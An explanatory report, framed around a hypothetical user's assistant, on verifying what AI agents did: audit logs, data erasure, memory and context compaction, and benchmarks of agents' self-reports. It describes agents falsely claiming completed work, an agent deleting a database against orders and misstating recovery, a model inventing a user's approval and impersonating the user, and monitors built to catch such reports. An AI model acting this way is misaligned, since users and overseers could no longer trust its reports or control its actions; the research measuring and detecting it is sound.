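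The mail server's own records would tell them apart. A single unauthorized email in those records, checked against a complete list of permissions, would disprove the claim that the agent always asks first. Proving the claim is much harder, because it requires independent records that would reveal any exception. So Ana could show that her assistant once acted without asking, but the provider would struggle to show that this was the only time.

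Dai and colleagues measured how much a second record helps. They logged the traffic between harness and model, and the processes the harness started, in a ledger the harness couldn't change. They then compared this ledger with the harness's own record. Items found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and items found only in the record had been invented or altered. In 84 runs for which they had fixed the rules beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no clean records.

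Those runs were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, not eight months of errands. If Ana's provider kept both records, comparing them would catch a faulty harness, but a dishonest provider could change both. In the experiment, the company that supplied the model had its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger exactly. A provider that runs its own model has no such outside copy, which is another reason to use the records that the insurer, the bank and the email service hold.

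An entry can also be false from the start. If the harness recorded that Ana had approved the hotel at 10:40 when she hadn't, the chain would preserve the false approval as securely as a real one. Even a genuine signature is limited evidence of what she wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates proof that the holder of a key authorized something from proof that a person intended the particular result, and argues that more cryptography can't close the gap. Ana might well have signed a mandate to manage her mailbox. A flawless record would then show that the assistant declined the interview under a valid permission, but not whether declining it was a good decision.

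### Erasing data from a record built to last

Suppose Ana's landlord asks the provider to erase his messages, and the provider has no legal ground to keep them. If the chain's hashes cover the messages directly, deleting one makes its entry impossible to check, so a lawful deletion looks like tampering.

The provider can avoid this by storing the messages separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. When it deletes a message, the hash stays and the chain still verifies. But a plain hash of a short text can reveal the text. If the text was a phone number, someone could hash every possible number until one matched. To prevent this guessing, the software can add a long random number, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. This works as long as the salt stays secret. Once the provider has deleted the message and the salt, nobody can test a guess.

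Another method is to encrypt the messages and destroy the key. Zhang suggests computing the hashes from the encrypted text, so that destroying the key makes the text unreadable but leaves the tree intact. Zhang hasn't implemented this. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that clears the encrypted contents of old entries and adds an entry recording that it did so. Its chain still verifies, and the record keeps the outcome of each decision. The same approach would let a provider keep different parts of a trace for different lengths of time.

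The provider would need a separate key for each entry or each person. With one key for Ana's whole account, it couldn't make the landlord's messages unreadable without losing everything else. When it destroyed a key, it would also have to destroy any backup copies.

Whether the remaining data is still personal depends partly on who has it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) address a similar problem, since a blockchain is a shared record that participants can't easily edit. According to 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025), the 2025 draft advised keeping personal data off the chain where possible and storing only hashes or similar references on it. That reduces the risk, but it doesn't automatically make the hashes anonymous. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that, under the Board's separate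 draft guidelines on anonymisation, the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

On that approach, an outside log that holds only the head of Ana's chain has a number computed from thousands of entries, and it is hard to see how that number could identify anyone. Her provider, however, may erase the landlord's message and still have an entry showing that Ana's assistant sent an email on day 60. That entry is plainly data about Ana, and it may also be data about the landlord if her other messages reveal who he is. The entry recording the deletion also needs some care, because "erased at the landlord's request" would add a new reference to him.

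## How accurately agents report their own actions

Most days Ana will read her assistant's completion report and decide from it whether she has anything left to do, without checking a hash or opening a log.

### Four errors in one report

Suppose that on day 131 Ana asked her assistant to cancel everything for the Porto trip and check whether her travel insurance would cover any money she couldn't get back.

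| What happened, according to the trace | What Ana reads in the report | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant never opened the travel insurance policy | "I read your travel policy and it doesn't cover this." | Claiming an action it didn't take |
| The airline's website returned an error when the assistant asked for a refund | "I've requested a refund for your flights." | Claiming success after a failure |
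| The assistant never opened the car hire booking | Nothing about the car | Leaving out a gap |
| The hotel agreed to refund €390 | "The hotel is refunding €480." | Misstating a detail |

Ana could spot the wrong hotel refund on her bank statement. The error involving the car is the hardest to notice because the report contains no false statement about it. She would have to remember the booking herself or find the charge later.

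None of this shows that the assistant meant to deceive her. Comparing a report with the trace is enough to show that the report is false, but showing deception would also require evidence that the model represented what had really happened and wrote something else in order to mislead. Such evidence is harder to get, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "knowing fabrication" among the problems that its researchers found by analysing the model's internal activity.

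Ana misses the airline's deadline either way. The difference matters more to the developer, because a model that has lost track of events needs better access to them, while one that writes a false report despite having the facts needs different training. It could also matter to Ana if false reports were concentrated in tasks that nobody was likely to check, because her occasional checks would then leave her with too good an impression of the rest.

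### Two cases from 2025

In April 2025 the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. When testers questioned these claims, the model tended to defend them, in one case by describing a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

Three months later Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives, even though he had told it not to change anything without permission. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

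These cases showed that agents sometimes make false reports, but not how often. Researchers have since counted, over thousands of runs, the times agents claimed work they hadn't done or reported success when they had failed. The main 2026 studies still don't test whether agents correctly tell users if damage can be undone, which Lemkin's agent got wrong.

### Agents that said they had read everything

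Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents long but feasible reviewing jobs and compared each final report with the files the agent had actually read. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
- a review of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files);
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files);
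- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files);
- a plan for a software team's next stretch of work (519 documents).

The instructions were neutral. They asked for a one-page brief and for an account of what the review had covered.

The researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as stored card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. They recorded in advance every line an agent would need to see to find each defect. They also checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped reporting it once they repaired the defect.

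The study ran each of twelve models 20 times per scenario. Eight were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, each running in its maker's own harness. The other four, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

Software measured what each agent had read, without any judgement by a model. It counted a whole file as touched if the results of the agent's tool calls contained even one line that occurred in no other file. This rule is generous, since in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

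Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the reports from incomplete runs. For each run, it received the agent's final message, any saved report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched. It then classified the report as disclosing the gap, omitting it or falsely claiming a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. When they had the judge repeat its work, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge's task was fairly easy because it was told which files the agent had missed.

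Agents left at least one required file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but 85 of those files had never entered its context. Smyth and colleagues counted this report as omitting a gap. In another run, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

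### What the percentages are percentages of

The 67.9% is a share of all runs. The study's range for misleading reports, 59% to 96% depending on the model, is a share of each model's incomplete runs. The last column below gives misleading reports as a share of each model's total runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Misleading reports, of incomplete runs | Misleading reports, of all runs |
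|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two scenarios) | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 47% |
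| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 57% |

Someone who has just received a report needs to know how likely it is that the review was complete, which neither column shows directly. In this test, the report mentioned a gap in 152 runs. Of the other 988 runs, 622 (63%) had incomplete reviews.

The results of a second experiment also look different depending on the denominator. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 more reviews with six of the models. They told the models to hand parts of the work to subagents (further agents that the main agent directs) in half the runs, and not to in the other half. With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that had misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. A user would be better off with subagents, but would still have little reason to trust a report that mentions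 no gaps.

Agents that falsely claimed their work was complete missed 58% of the planted defects they could have found, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers at least knew that defects might remain.

These rates don't carry over to everyday errands. The researchers deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing versions of Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Ana's insurance renewal involved about 20 tool calls and one quote, so the agent had much less to skip. A request like "Read everything my landlord has ever sent me and tell me whether he promised a new boiler" would be much closer to the test.

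Evidence from real use suggests lower rates, though it measures something different. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-5.6 misbehaved on coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. The most common kind of misbehaviour appeared in about 0.25% of tasks. That figure depends on a monitor noticing the problem, and a report that omits a few files is easy to miss. Smyth and colleagues also cite a study of 20,574 real coding sessions. Of the episodes of misalignment it found between agents and developers, about 23% were inaccurate self-reports.

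### Errands that failed

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents' claims of success after failure. Advani analysed 9,876 published runs in which agents from eight model families served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. After each run, software compared the company's database with what it should have contained. For example, an agent might tell a customer it had refunded $686 to their card when the database held no record of a refund.

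The agents failed in 1,730 runs and reported success in 616 of those, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. Advani found these reports by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been processed". A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the search's labels in 91.5% of cases. Another 21% of the failures were ambiguous, so the true number of false reports could be somewhat higher.

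The rate of false success varied widely by setting. It accounted for 45% of failures at the airline and slightly more at the shop, or about one run in ten in each, but only 3% of failures at the phone company. There, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check its state. An agent may be less likely to falsely report success when the customer can say that the phone still doesn't work. Advani calls this a hypothesis, since the phone company was the only setting where the customer could do this and may have differed in other ways.

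Advani's second set of tasks, which covers email, calendars, payments and shopping, is the closest to Ana's. When agents failed a task and declared an outcome, they declared success 75.8% of the time. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figure excludes two of the four agent designs because they declared success every time they finished. The result is better evidence that agents falsely report success on personal errands than of how often they do so now.

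Advani tested whether a second model could catch these errors by having five models read runs and judge whether the agent had finished the task. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing language, and showing them the full task specification didn't help. When each method could flag 10% of runs for a person to review, the best judge found 13% of the false successes, while a simple program based on word and word-pair frequencies found 72%. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it worked much worse when moved from the airline to the shop.

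The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models might do better. Ana would still learn more from the airline's confirmation email than from asking another assistant whether the report sounded right.

### When the agent can't do the task as asked

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what agents report when something blocks the task. They define "agent completion unfaithfulness" with two judgements, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. φ_exec is 1 if the trace supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. φ_report is 1 if the agent claims or strongly implies in its final report that it completed the task. The report is unfaithful when φ_exec < φ_report, meaning the agent reported a completion that the trace doesn't support.

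Under this definition, an agent may use a substitute as long as it tells the user. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her insurance policy document, but the file won't open, so the agent summarizes the insurer's website instead. Its report is faithful if it says it used the website. It is unfaithful if it claims to have summarized her document, even if every sentence in the summary is true of her policy.

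The researchers used five kinds of task that agents couldn't complete as instructed. In some, the tool for reading a file was broken. In others, the file lacked the answer, a similarly named file was a tempting substitute, or the agent couldn't download the required source. For comparison, they also built tasks that agents could complete. The agents ran on three small open models: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B.

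MCAIR is designed to detect an unfaithful report before the user receives it. At each step, it records the activations (internal numbers) of one layer of the model as the model finishes reading its input. It then joins three sets of activations into one list, z: those from the first step, an average over the last two or three steps, and those from the current step. The formula p = σ(w · z + b) turns z into a risk between 0 and 1. The weights w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number to one in that range.

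The method ranked a randomly chosen unfaithful run above a randomly chosen faithful one 91% to 93% of the time. The better of the two judge models, which read the agent's files and trace, did so about 84% of the time. On average, the risk was already higher during the task in runs that ended with a false report. The method may have succeeded partly by telling possible tasks from impossible ones, because the agent had completed the task in 63% of the faithful runs.

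When the risk exceeds 0.5, the harness interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether a tool failed, whether it used another source, and whether the evidence supports its progress so far. It prompts a similar check before the final report. Xu and colleagues tested this on two of the models under three instructions.

| Model and instruction | Unfaithful reports without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
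| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, told to report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |

With the correction, the average rate of false reports falls from about 57% to 16%. That is a drop of 40.6 percentage points, or roughly seven in ten of the false reports, though Xu and colleagues call it a 40.6% reduction. A plain instruction to be honest about limitations achieved a good part of that drop on its own and takes almost no effort to add. These rates come from small models on tasks chosen to be impossible, so they are weak evidence of how often Ana's assistant would misreport an ordinary errand.

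MCAIR requires access to the model's internal activity. Ana's provider could run it if the provider hosts its own model, but Ana and an auditor with only the trace could not.

### Whether newer models report more accurately

OpenAI's own tests, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), suggest that Astra reports its work more accurately than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks selected to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the agent needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. Astra is also the model behind OpenAI's dots, so the comparison is directly relevant to products like Ana's assistant.

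The text gives no absolute rates for either test, so a fourfold improvement could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. OpenAI also warns that the coding rates wouldn't match those in ordinary use, partly because it chose difficult cases. It ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage such reports.

Anthropic likewise found that its September model falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier Claude models did. But it was less honest under pressure, more often following instructions to state something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low.

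Some of the remaining errors are serious for a record of consent. During internal use at Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation in which the user told it to go ahead. In another case, it told a subagent that it was the human user and had written a set of comments itself. Anthropic found behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Still, if the approval field in Ana's action history came from the model's account rather than her click, an invented approval would look the same as a real one.

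The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Digital Applied (2026) reviewed Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reports were misleading. These results needn't conflict, because the tasks differ. In Anthropic's test, the model summarizes a transcript already in front of it, while in OverclaimBench it has to do hours' worth of dull reading and then say how much it did.

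Progress hasn't been steady. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 had, and Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 also sometimes lied to users. On OverclaimBench, the more capable Claude and GPT models gave fewer misleading reports mostly because they finished more of the work, and they weren't more honest about what they left incomplete.

### Why agents report things that didn't happen

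The most common explanation for inaccurate reports is how models are trained. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader sees only the closing message, an agent that does half the work and writes "done" scores as well as one that does all of it, and better than one that does half and admits it. Over many rounds, this unintentionally makes the model more likely to write "done" when the work is unfinished.

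According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. Perhaps learning to admit failure on impossible tasks doesn't teach models to admit that they haven't finished a long one.

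Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they cite an experiment by Wen and others (2025) in which training on human feedback made a model better at convincing its evaluators without making it correspondingly more correct. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but it didn't cover agents' reports of their own actions.

A model could also learn to overclaim without any grader rewarding a false report. If its training tasks were easy enough that it always did the work and said so, it could not have learned which of the two was being rewarded. The problem would appear only on a harder job, such as one with 240 files, where the model might claim work it hadn't done. OverclaimBench can't distinguish this explanation from the previous one, since both predict the same reports.

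Lost context may also cause inaccurate reports when an assistant works for months. Compaction might reduce the airline's error message to "handled the flights", and the model would then report that it had requested the refund.

Lost context can't be the main cause of the OverclaimBench results, at least for the proprietary models. The largest of the five sets of files would have filled 76% of the smallest context window among those models, and the other four at most 27%. Lost context doesn't seem to explain most of the false reports in MCAIR either. Most of them disappeared after a correction that only prompted the agent to look back at its own history, without giving it new facts about what had happened. The agent probably already had the evidence in those runs. Neither study compared reports written before and after compaction, so they don't show how much lost context would add to false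 reporting over Ana's 240 days.

The last explanation is that models fill gaps with plausible text. A language model learns by predicting what text comes next, and a long series of tool calls usually ends with a message that the job is done. When the model lacks a detail, or the detail is unusual, it may write what normally appears there.

Smyth and colleagues saw something like this when they gave a model just one of the defective proofs. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and didn't mention the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, though the faulty step was the only one without any. The model had the right file in its context but described the proof one would expect to find there. An assistant could similarly read an unusual exclusion in Ana's travel policy and report the standard one.

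The researchers offer this as an interpretation of the reports they saw, not as an established mechanism. To test it, someone could give models pairs of documents that differ only in how unusual one clause is, and count how often the report gives the usual clause in place of the unusual one.

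## When a summary can stand in for the log

A completion report covers one task, and the agent that writes it usually still has the trace in its context. Ana's question in month eight covers 720 tasks. The record of those tasks is 36 million tokens, or roughly 27 million words, which would take her about 1,800 hours to read. She needs a model to summarize it, and how far she can trust the summary depends largely on what the model is summarizing.

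### Three sources for the same answer

| Source | What it might hold on day 240 about the insurance renewal | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The full log | The quote, Ana's approval, the €312 payment and the insurer's confirmation number | The model overlooks an entry among thousands |
| The assistant's memory | "Ana has home insurance until next year" | The entry is out of date, or the assistant never stored one |
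| Earlier summaries | "Handled the home insurance" | An earlier rewrite dropped or changed a detail |

The log is the most reliable source, but it takes the most work to use. It is far too big to fit in the model's context window, but the harness can pass it to the model one task at a time or search it for all payments.

Memory is quicker, but it is meant to be up to date. After day 131, the assistant should remember that Ana isn't going to Porto and can forget the booking. Her question is about the past, so she needs the booking, the cancellation and their order. *Supersede* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now run background processes that rewrite users' memories to keep them current. Even if those processes worked perfectly, they would remove some of what she is asking about.

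An assistant that runs continuously can most easily draw on its earlier summaries, because they are already in its context. But according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), anything a compaction discards doesn't reach the model in later steps of the session. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes a rival method, adds that nobody can detect compaction errors from the shortened text alone. Ana would have the same difficulty, since a page that leaves out the recruiter can read as fluently as one that includes the recruiter.

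### How loss builds up

Suppose the harness keeps one running summary, a model rewrites it every week, and each rewrite keeps a given fact with probability 0.98. After n rewrites, the fact survives with probability 0.98^n. By day 240, a fact from Ana's first week has been through 34 rewrites, so the probability that it is still in the summary is 0.98^34, or about 0.50.

The result is very sensitive to the weekly figure. The fact survives with probability 0.71 if that figure is 0.99, but only 0.17 if it is 0.95. Recent events are more likely to survive. By day 240, the summary has been rewritten only seven times since the refusal on day 190, so the refusal survives with probability 0.87.

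This calculation assumes independence, meaning that each rewrite has the same chance of dropping the fact whatever happened in earlier ones. In practice, some facts are dropped more easily than others. More facts can then survive, because those left after the early rewrites are mostly the ones the model tends to keep. If the model never drops half of the facts and keeps each of the others with probability 0.96, the average for the first week is still 0.98, but about 62% of the facts survive all 34 weeks. Ana may also mention her policy again, which would restore a lost fact.

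Losses could also be worse than the formula suggests. If the summary has a fixed length, each week's new facts leave less room for old ones. The formula also doesn't account for facts that survive in a changed form. If one rewrite reduces the airline's error message to "handled the flights", later rewrites may preserve the mistake.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured a curve of this kind. Its agents rebuilt software tools in runs long enough to need many compactions. Three rules against cheating appeared once, in the first message. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness prompted the model to keep constraints that should persist.

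After ten rewrites, 36% of the rules remained, compared with the roughly 3% that would have remained if every rewrite had lost rules at the same rate as the first. The loss was heavy at first and then slowed, as it would if some facts survive rewriting better than others. Differences between models probably explain part of this, because Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked 0.51 rules on average and GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73. Because rules are not events, the curve is better evidence of how the loss changes over repeated rewrites than of how much would be lost in Ana's case.

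### What one compaction loses

A single rewrite can lose a lot of information if it shortens the text enough. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a rewrite usually removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and that two runs may keep different details.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each task partway, had a model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the shortened version. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve models, and 68.5% with the best model, Claude Opus 5. Some failures may be due to the step limit, since the agent could take no more steps than the original successful run had needed.

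The damage depended on where the information was stored. In web research, where the findings existed only in the history, the success rate fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came at three quarters. In coding, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1% over the same range, because the files preserved the work already done. Ana's assistant is somewhere in between, because her bank, insurer and mailbox hold the results of its actions, but its failed attempts and its reasons for choosing one option over another may exist only in the history. A compacted summary is therefore likely to be a weaker record of why the assistant acted than of what it did.

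Chen and colleagues also found that the agent tended to repeat finished work when the summary had left something out, and was more likely to stop too early when the summary presented a tentative finding as settled. Presenting a tentative finding as settled is the worse error in a record for a user, because "the airline may refund this" could become "the airline is refunding this", and Ana would stop pursuing the refund.

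*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summarizing discards exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases first, and keeps general patterns. In a summary, Ana's "renew it if the price hasn't gone up much" could easily become "renew the insurance", which leaves out the condition she would want to argue about.

Summaries also tend to drop instructions about what not to do. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them overall, including only 6% of those describing what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

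In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses when they planted such instructions in long conversations. On average, the summaries kept the instructions 17% of the time. In a separate test, an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but wait for approval before deleting them. It never deleted emails without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted some without approval in 30 of the 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Most of the models were fairly small open ones, so a leading product would probably keep such instructions more than 17% of the time.

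These instructions are part of the evidence of what Ana authorized. If she had told the assistant never to answer recruiters, and a compaction dropped that instruction, a later summary could make the refusal look routine.

The remedy in *Lost in Context Compaction* used a small model to read only the user's messages and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list. The harness attached this list unchanged to each summary, and retention of the instructions rose above 90%. A provider could record payments and approvals the same way, by copying them once and never letting a model rewrite them.

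### Invented, outdated and missing memories

The best evidence about real memories suggests that fairly few are invented. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each ChatGPT memory with what the user had said. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. The study examined only what ChatGPT had stored, so it can't show what was missing.

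*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also measured omissions. It tested six memory systems that developers can add to an assistant, using long generated conversations for 20 invented users, with 14,948 facts to remember.

| Type of error | What the study counted | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or wrong | Answers containing false information | 15% | 30% |
| Outdated | Changes that the system failed to record | 37% | 94% |
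| Omitted | Facts that the system never stored | 26% | 85% |

MemOS had the best result in each row, and some of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company that developed it. The researchers also planted false suggestions in the conversations to mislead the systems, so ordinary use should be easier. Even so, these systems missed things much more often than they made things up, and the gap between the rows is too large to ignore.

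The systems in this test were particularly bad at detecting change. If Ana's memory contains the line about being happy in her job, and she later tells the assistant she is fed up, these systems would often have kept only the old line.

Storing both versions creates a different problem. Murshed (2026) points out in *StaleBench* that a search for someone's current employer matches the old entry and the new one equally well, because both name the person. In a test with 892 real facts that had changed over time, two ways of managing memory returned the same top result for every question. But when the entries had no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed by 30 percentage points with one model and 66 with another, presumably because the models relied on outdated versions further down the results.

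Even a model that recognizes that a memory is outdated may still act on it. *STALE* (2026) tested this in 400 scenarios and found that models were also easily misled by questions that assumed the outdated fact. If Ana forgot about the cancellation and asked when her flight to Porto left, the assistant might give her a departure time.

### Building the account from the trace

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, tested a method that goes back to the source. It splits the work between a model and ordinary code:

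1. The software converts the trace into a standard sequence of actions and observations.
2. A model divides the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. For Ana's renewal, these might be finding the new price, comparing it with last year's and paying.
3. At each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent was treating as settled, judging by its next action, and what evidence there was for each. Every proposal has to point to an entry in the trace.
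4. Code rejects proposals that point to nothing, or to the wrong kind of entry. It then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and labels each requirement.
5. A model writes the account for the user from this structured report, without going back to the raw trace.

If Ana's assistant had paid without looking up last year's price, the code would have labeled the comparison "ungrounded", because the assistant acted as if the requirement were settled when nothing in the trace supported that. The label doesn't explain why the assistant did this, but it shows Ana what to ask about.

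To score the reports, a human annotator built a reference version from each trace. A report's faithfulness score is the fraction of the reference's requirements, across all steps, that it represents correctly. Any discrepancy counts as a miss, including a pointer to the wrong piece of evidence.

On 63 reports covering 32 traces, the method averaged 0.816. The same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged 0.061 when asked to produce the whole report in one go. It had to fill in a complicated form, and one wrong field was enough to lose a requirement, so the score doesn't mean that 94% of its statements were false. In a fairer comparison, using the finished accounts, people judged all 32 from the full method at least partly faithful to the trace, compared with about half of those the model wrote directly from the trace.

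Longer traces didn't seem to lower the method's scores. For one of the three agents, it scored 0.90 on traces of up to 10 steps, 0.86 on those of 11 to 30 and 0.94 on longer ones, while the directly prompted model scored 0.12, 0.08 and 0. Each figure comes from only three to five traces. The method's lowest score, 0.64, was on a set of short traces that mostly contained the agent's reasoning and had no explicit tool calls, so the quality of the logging may matter more than the length of the task.

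All the tasks involved answering questions, and none lasted for months. The method looks suitable for explaining one of Ana's errands, but something would still have to combine 720 explanations.

### Five ways to check a summary

The easiest check is to have ordinary code fill in whatever parts of the summary it can. A short program can count the emails and add up the payments in well under a second, and it will copy the hotel's €390 refund without changing it to €480. But it can't detect that an interview was turned down in one of the emails. If a failed payment is logged as successful, the total will also be wrong.

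For the parts a model has to write, the harness can require every sentence to link to the log entries behind it. These links take little work to produce, though Ana needs time to open them. If the summary falsely said that the assistant had read her travel policy, the claim would stand out because there would be no entry to link to. But a link can also lead to a real entry that doesn't support the sentence. The survey by Wang and colleagues therefore uses the term "candidate" for links that show only where the content may have come from, and distinguishes them from established support.

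Links help readers find false statements much more easily than omissions, because an omitted event has no link to follow. The harness can partly fix this by checking which log entries the summary doesn't link to. If the summary links to 270 of Ana's 288 consequential entries, code can list the other 18 underneath. She would then see the refusal even if the model had left it out, provided that the rules for choosing the 288 had selected it.

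A second model can compare the summary with the record, which takes roughly as much processing as reading the record again. Vineis and colleagues had a model check accounts against their structured reports. It rejected 14 of the 16 accounts that people had found unfaithful to the trace, but also about 20 that people had accepted. In a check for completeness, it identified only 9 of the 25 accounts that people considered incomplete. Like links, then, this check is weak at catching omissions, and Ana would also have to deal with false alarms.

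Using several models doesn't necessarily help. Yuan and colleagues warn against treating agreement as faithfulness, because attempts at the same problem often share an unstated assumption. For example, three copies of a model could all take "handled the flights" to mean that the airline had agreed to a refund.

Ana could also audit the summary herself. Suppose it misreports or omits 14 of the 288 consequential entries. If she picks 20 entries at random from the log and looks for each one in the summary, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error. With 60 entries, the chance is above 95%. At a minute per entry, the smaller audit takes 20 minutes. She has to draw the sample from the log because checking sentences from the summary would never reveal an omission.

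Such an audit is good at detecting widespread carelessness in a summary but poor at finding one serious mistake. If the refusal were the only missing entry, checking 20 entries would find it 7% of the time. Checking every large payment and sampling the rest would make sense.

The most independent check is to ask the other party. Ana's insurer can confirm the policy and the price, and the hotel can confirm the refund. But this takes time, and it could be awkward to ask a recruiter whether she had turned them down. Each party also knows only its own side, so the insurer can't tell her whether the assistant saw a cheaper quote elsewhere. Ana usually has to know whom to ask, too. Her bank statement and sent folder are exceptions because they list every payment and every sent email, including any that the summary omitted.

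### Which of Ana's requests need the log

| Ana's request | What she needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Remind me what we did about the boiler." | A summary | She was involved and would probably notice a mistake |
| "How many emails have you sent for me?" | A count made by code | A model adds nothing except possible errors |
| "What have you done for me since the beginning?" | A summary with links, and a list of the entries it leaves out | She can't spot an omission by reading |
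| "Did I agree to that price?" | The linked entry for her approval | The wording and the time both matter |
| "Why did you turn down the interview?" | Linked entries, and a rerun of the task if possible | A summary would probably contain only a plausible reason |
| "The hotel still owes me €90." | The raw log, with the hotel's and the bank's records | Someone else will contest her account |

How much detail Ana needs depends more on what happens if the answer is wrong than on the subject of her request. A summary is enough when a mistake would do little harm or when she would soon notice it. She needs linked entries when she intends to rely on the answer and couldn't otherwise tell that something was missing. She needs the raw log when someone else has reason to dispute what she says.

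Her question in month eight falls into the middle group, and answering it well means avoiding the chain of rewrites. The harness could summarize each task once, directly from the trace, soon after the task ends. Summarizing one task at a time also keeps the input shorter, and *Lost in Context Compaction* found that models kept far more of a user's instructions from short inputs than from long ones. In one setting, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the input grew towards 100,000.

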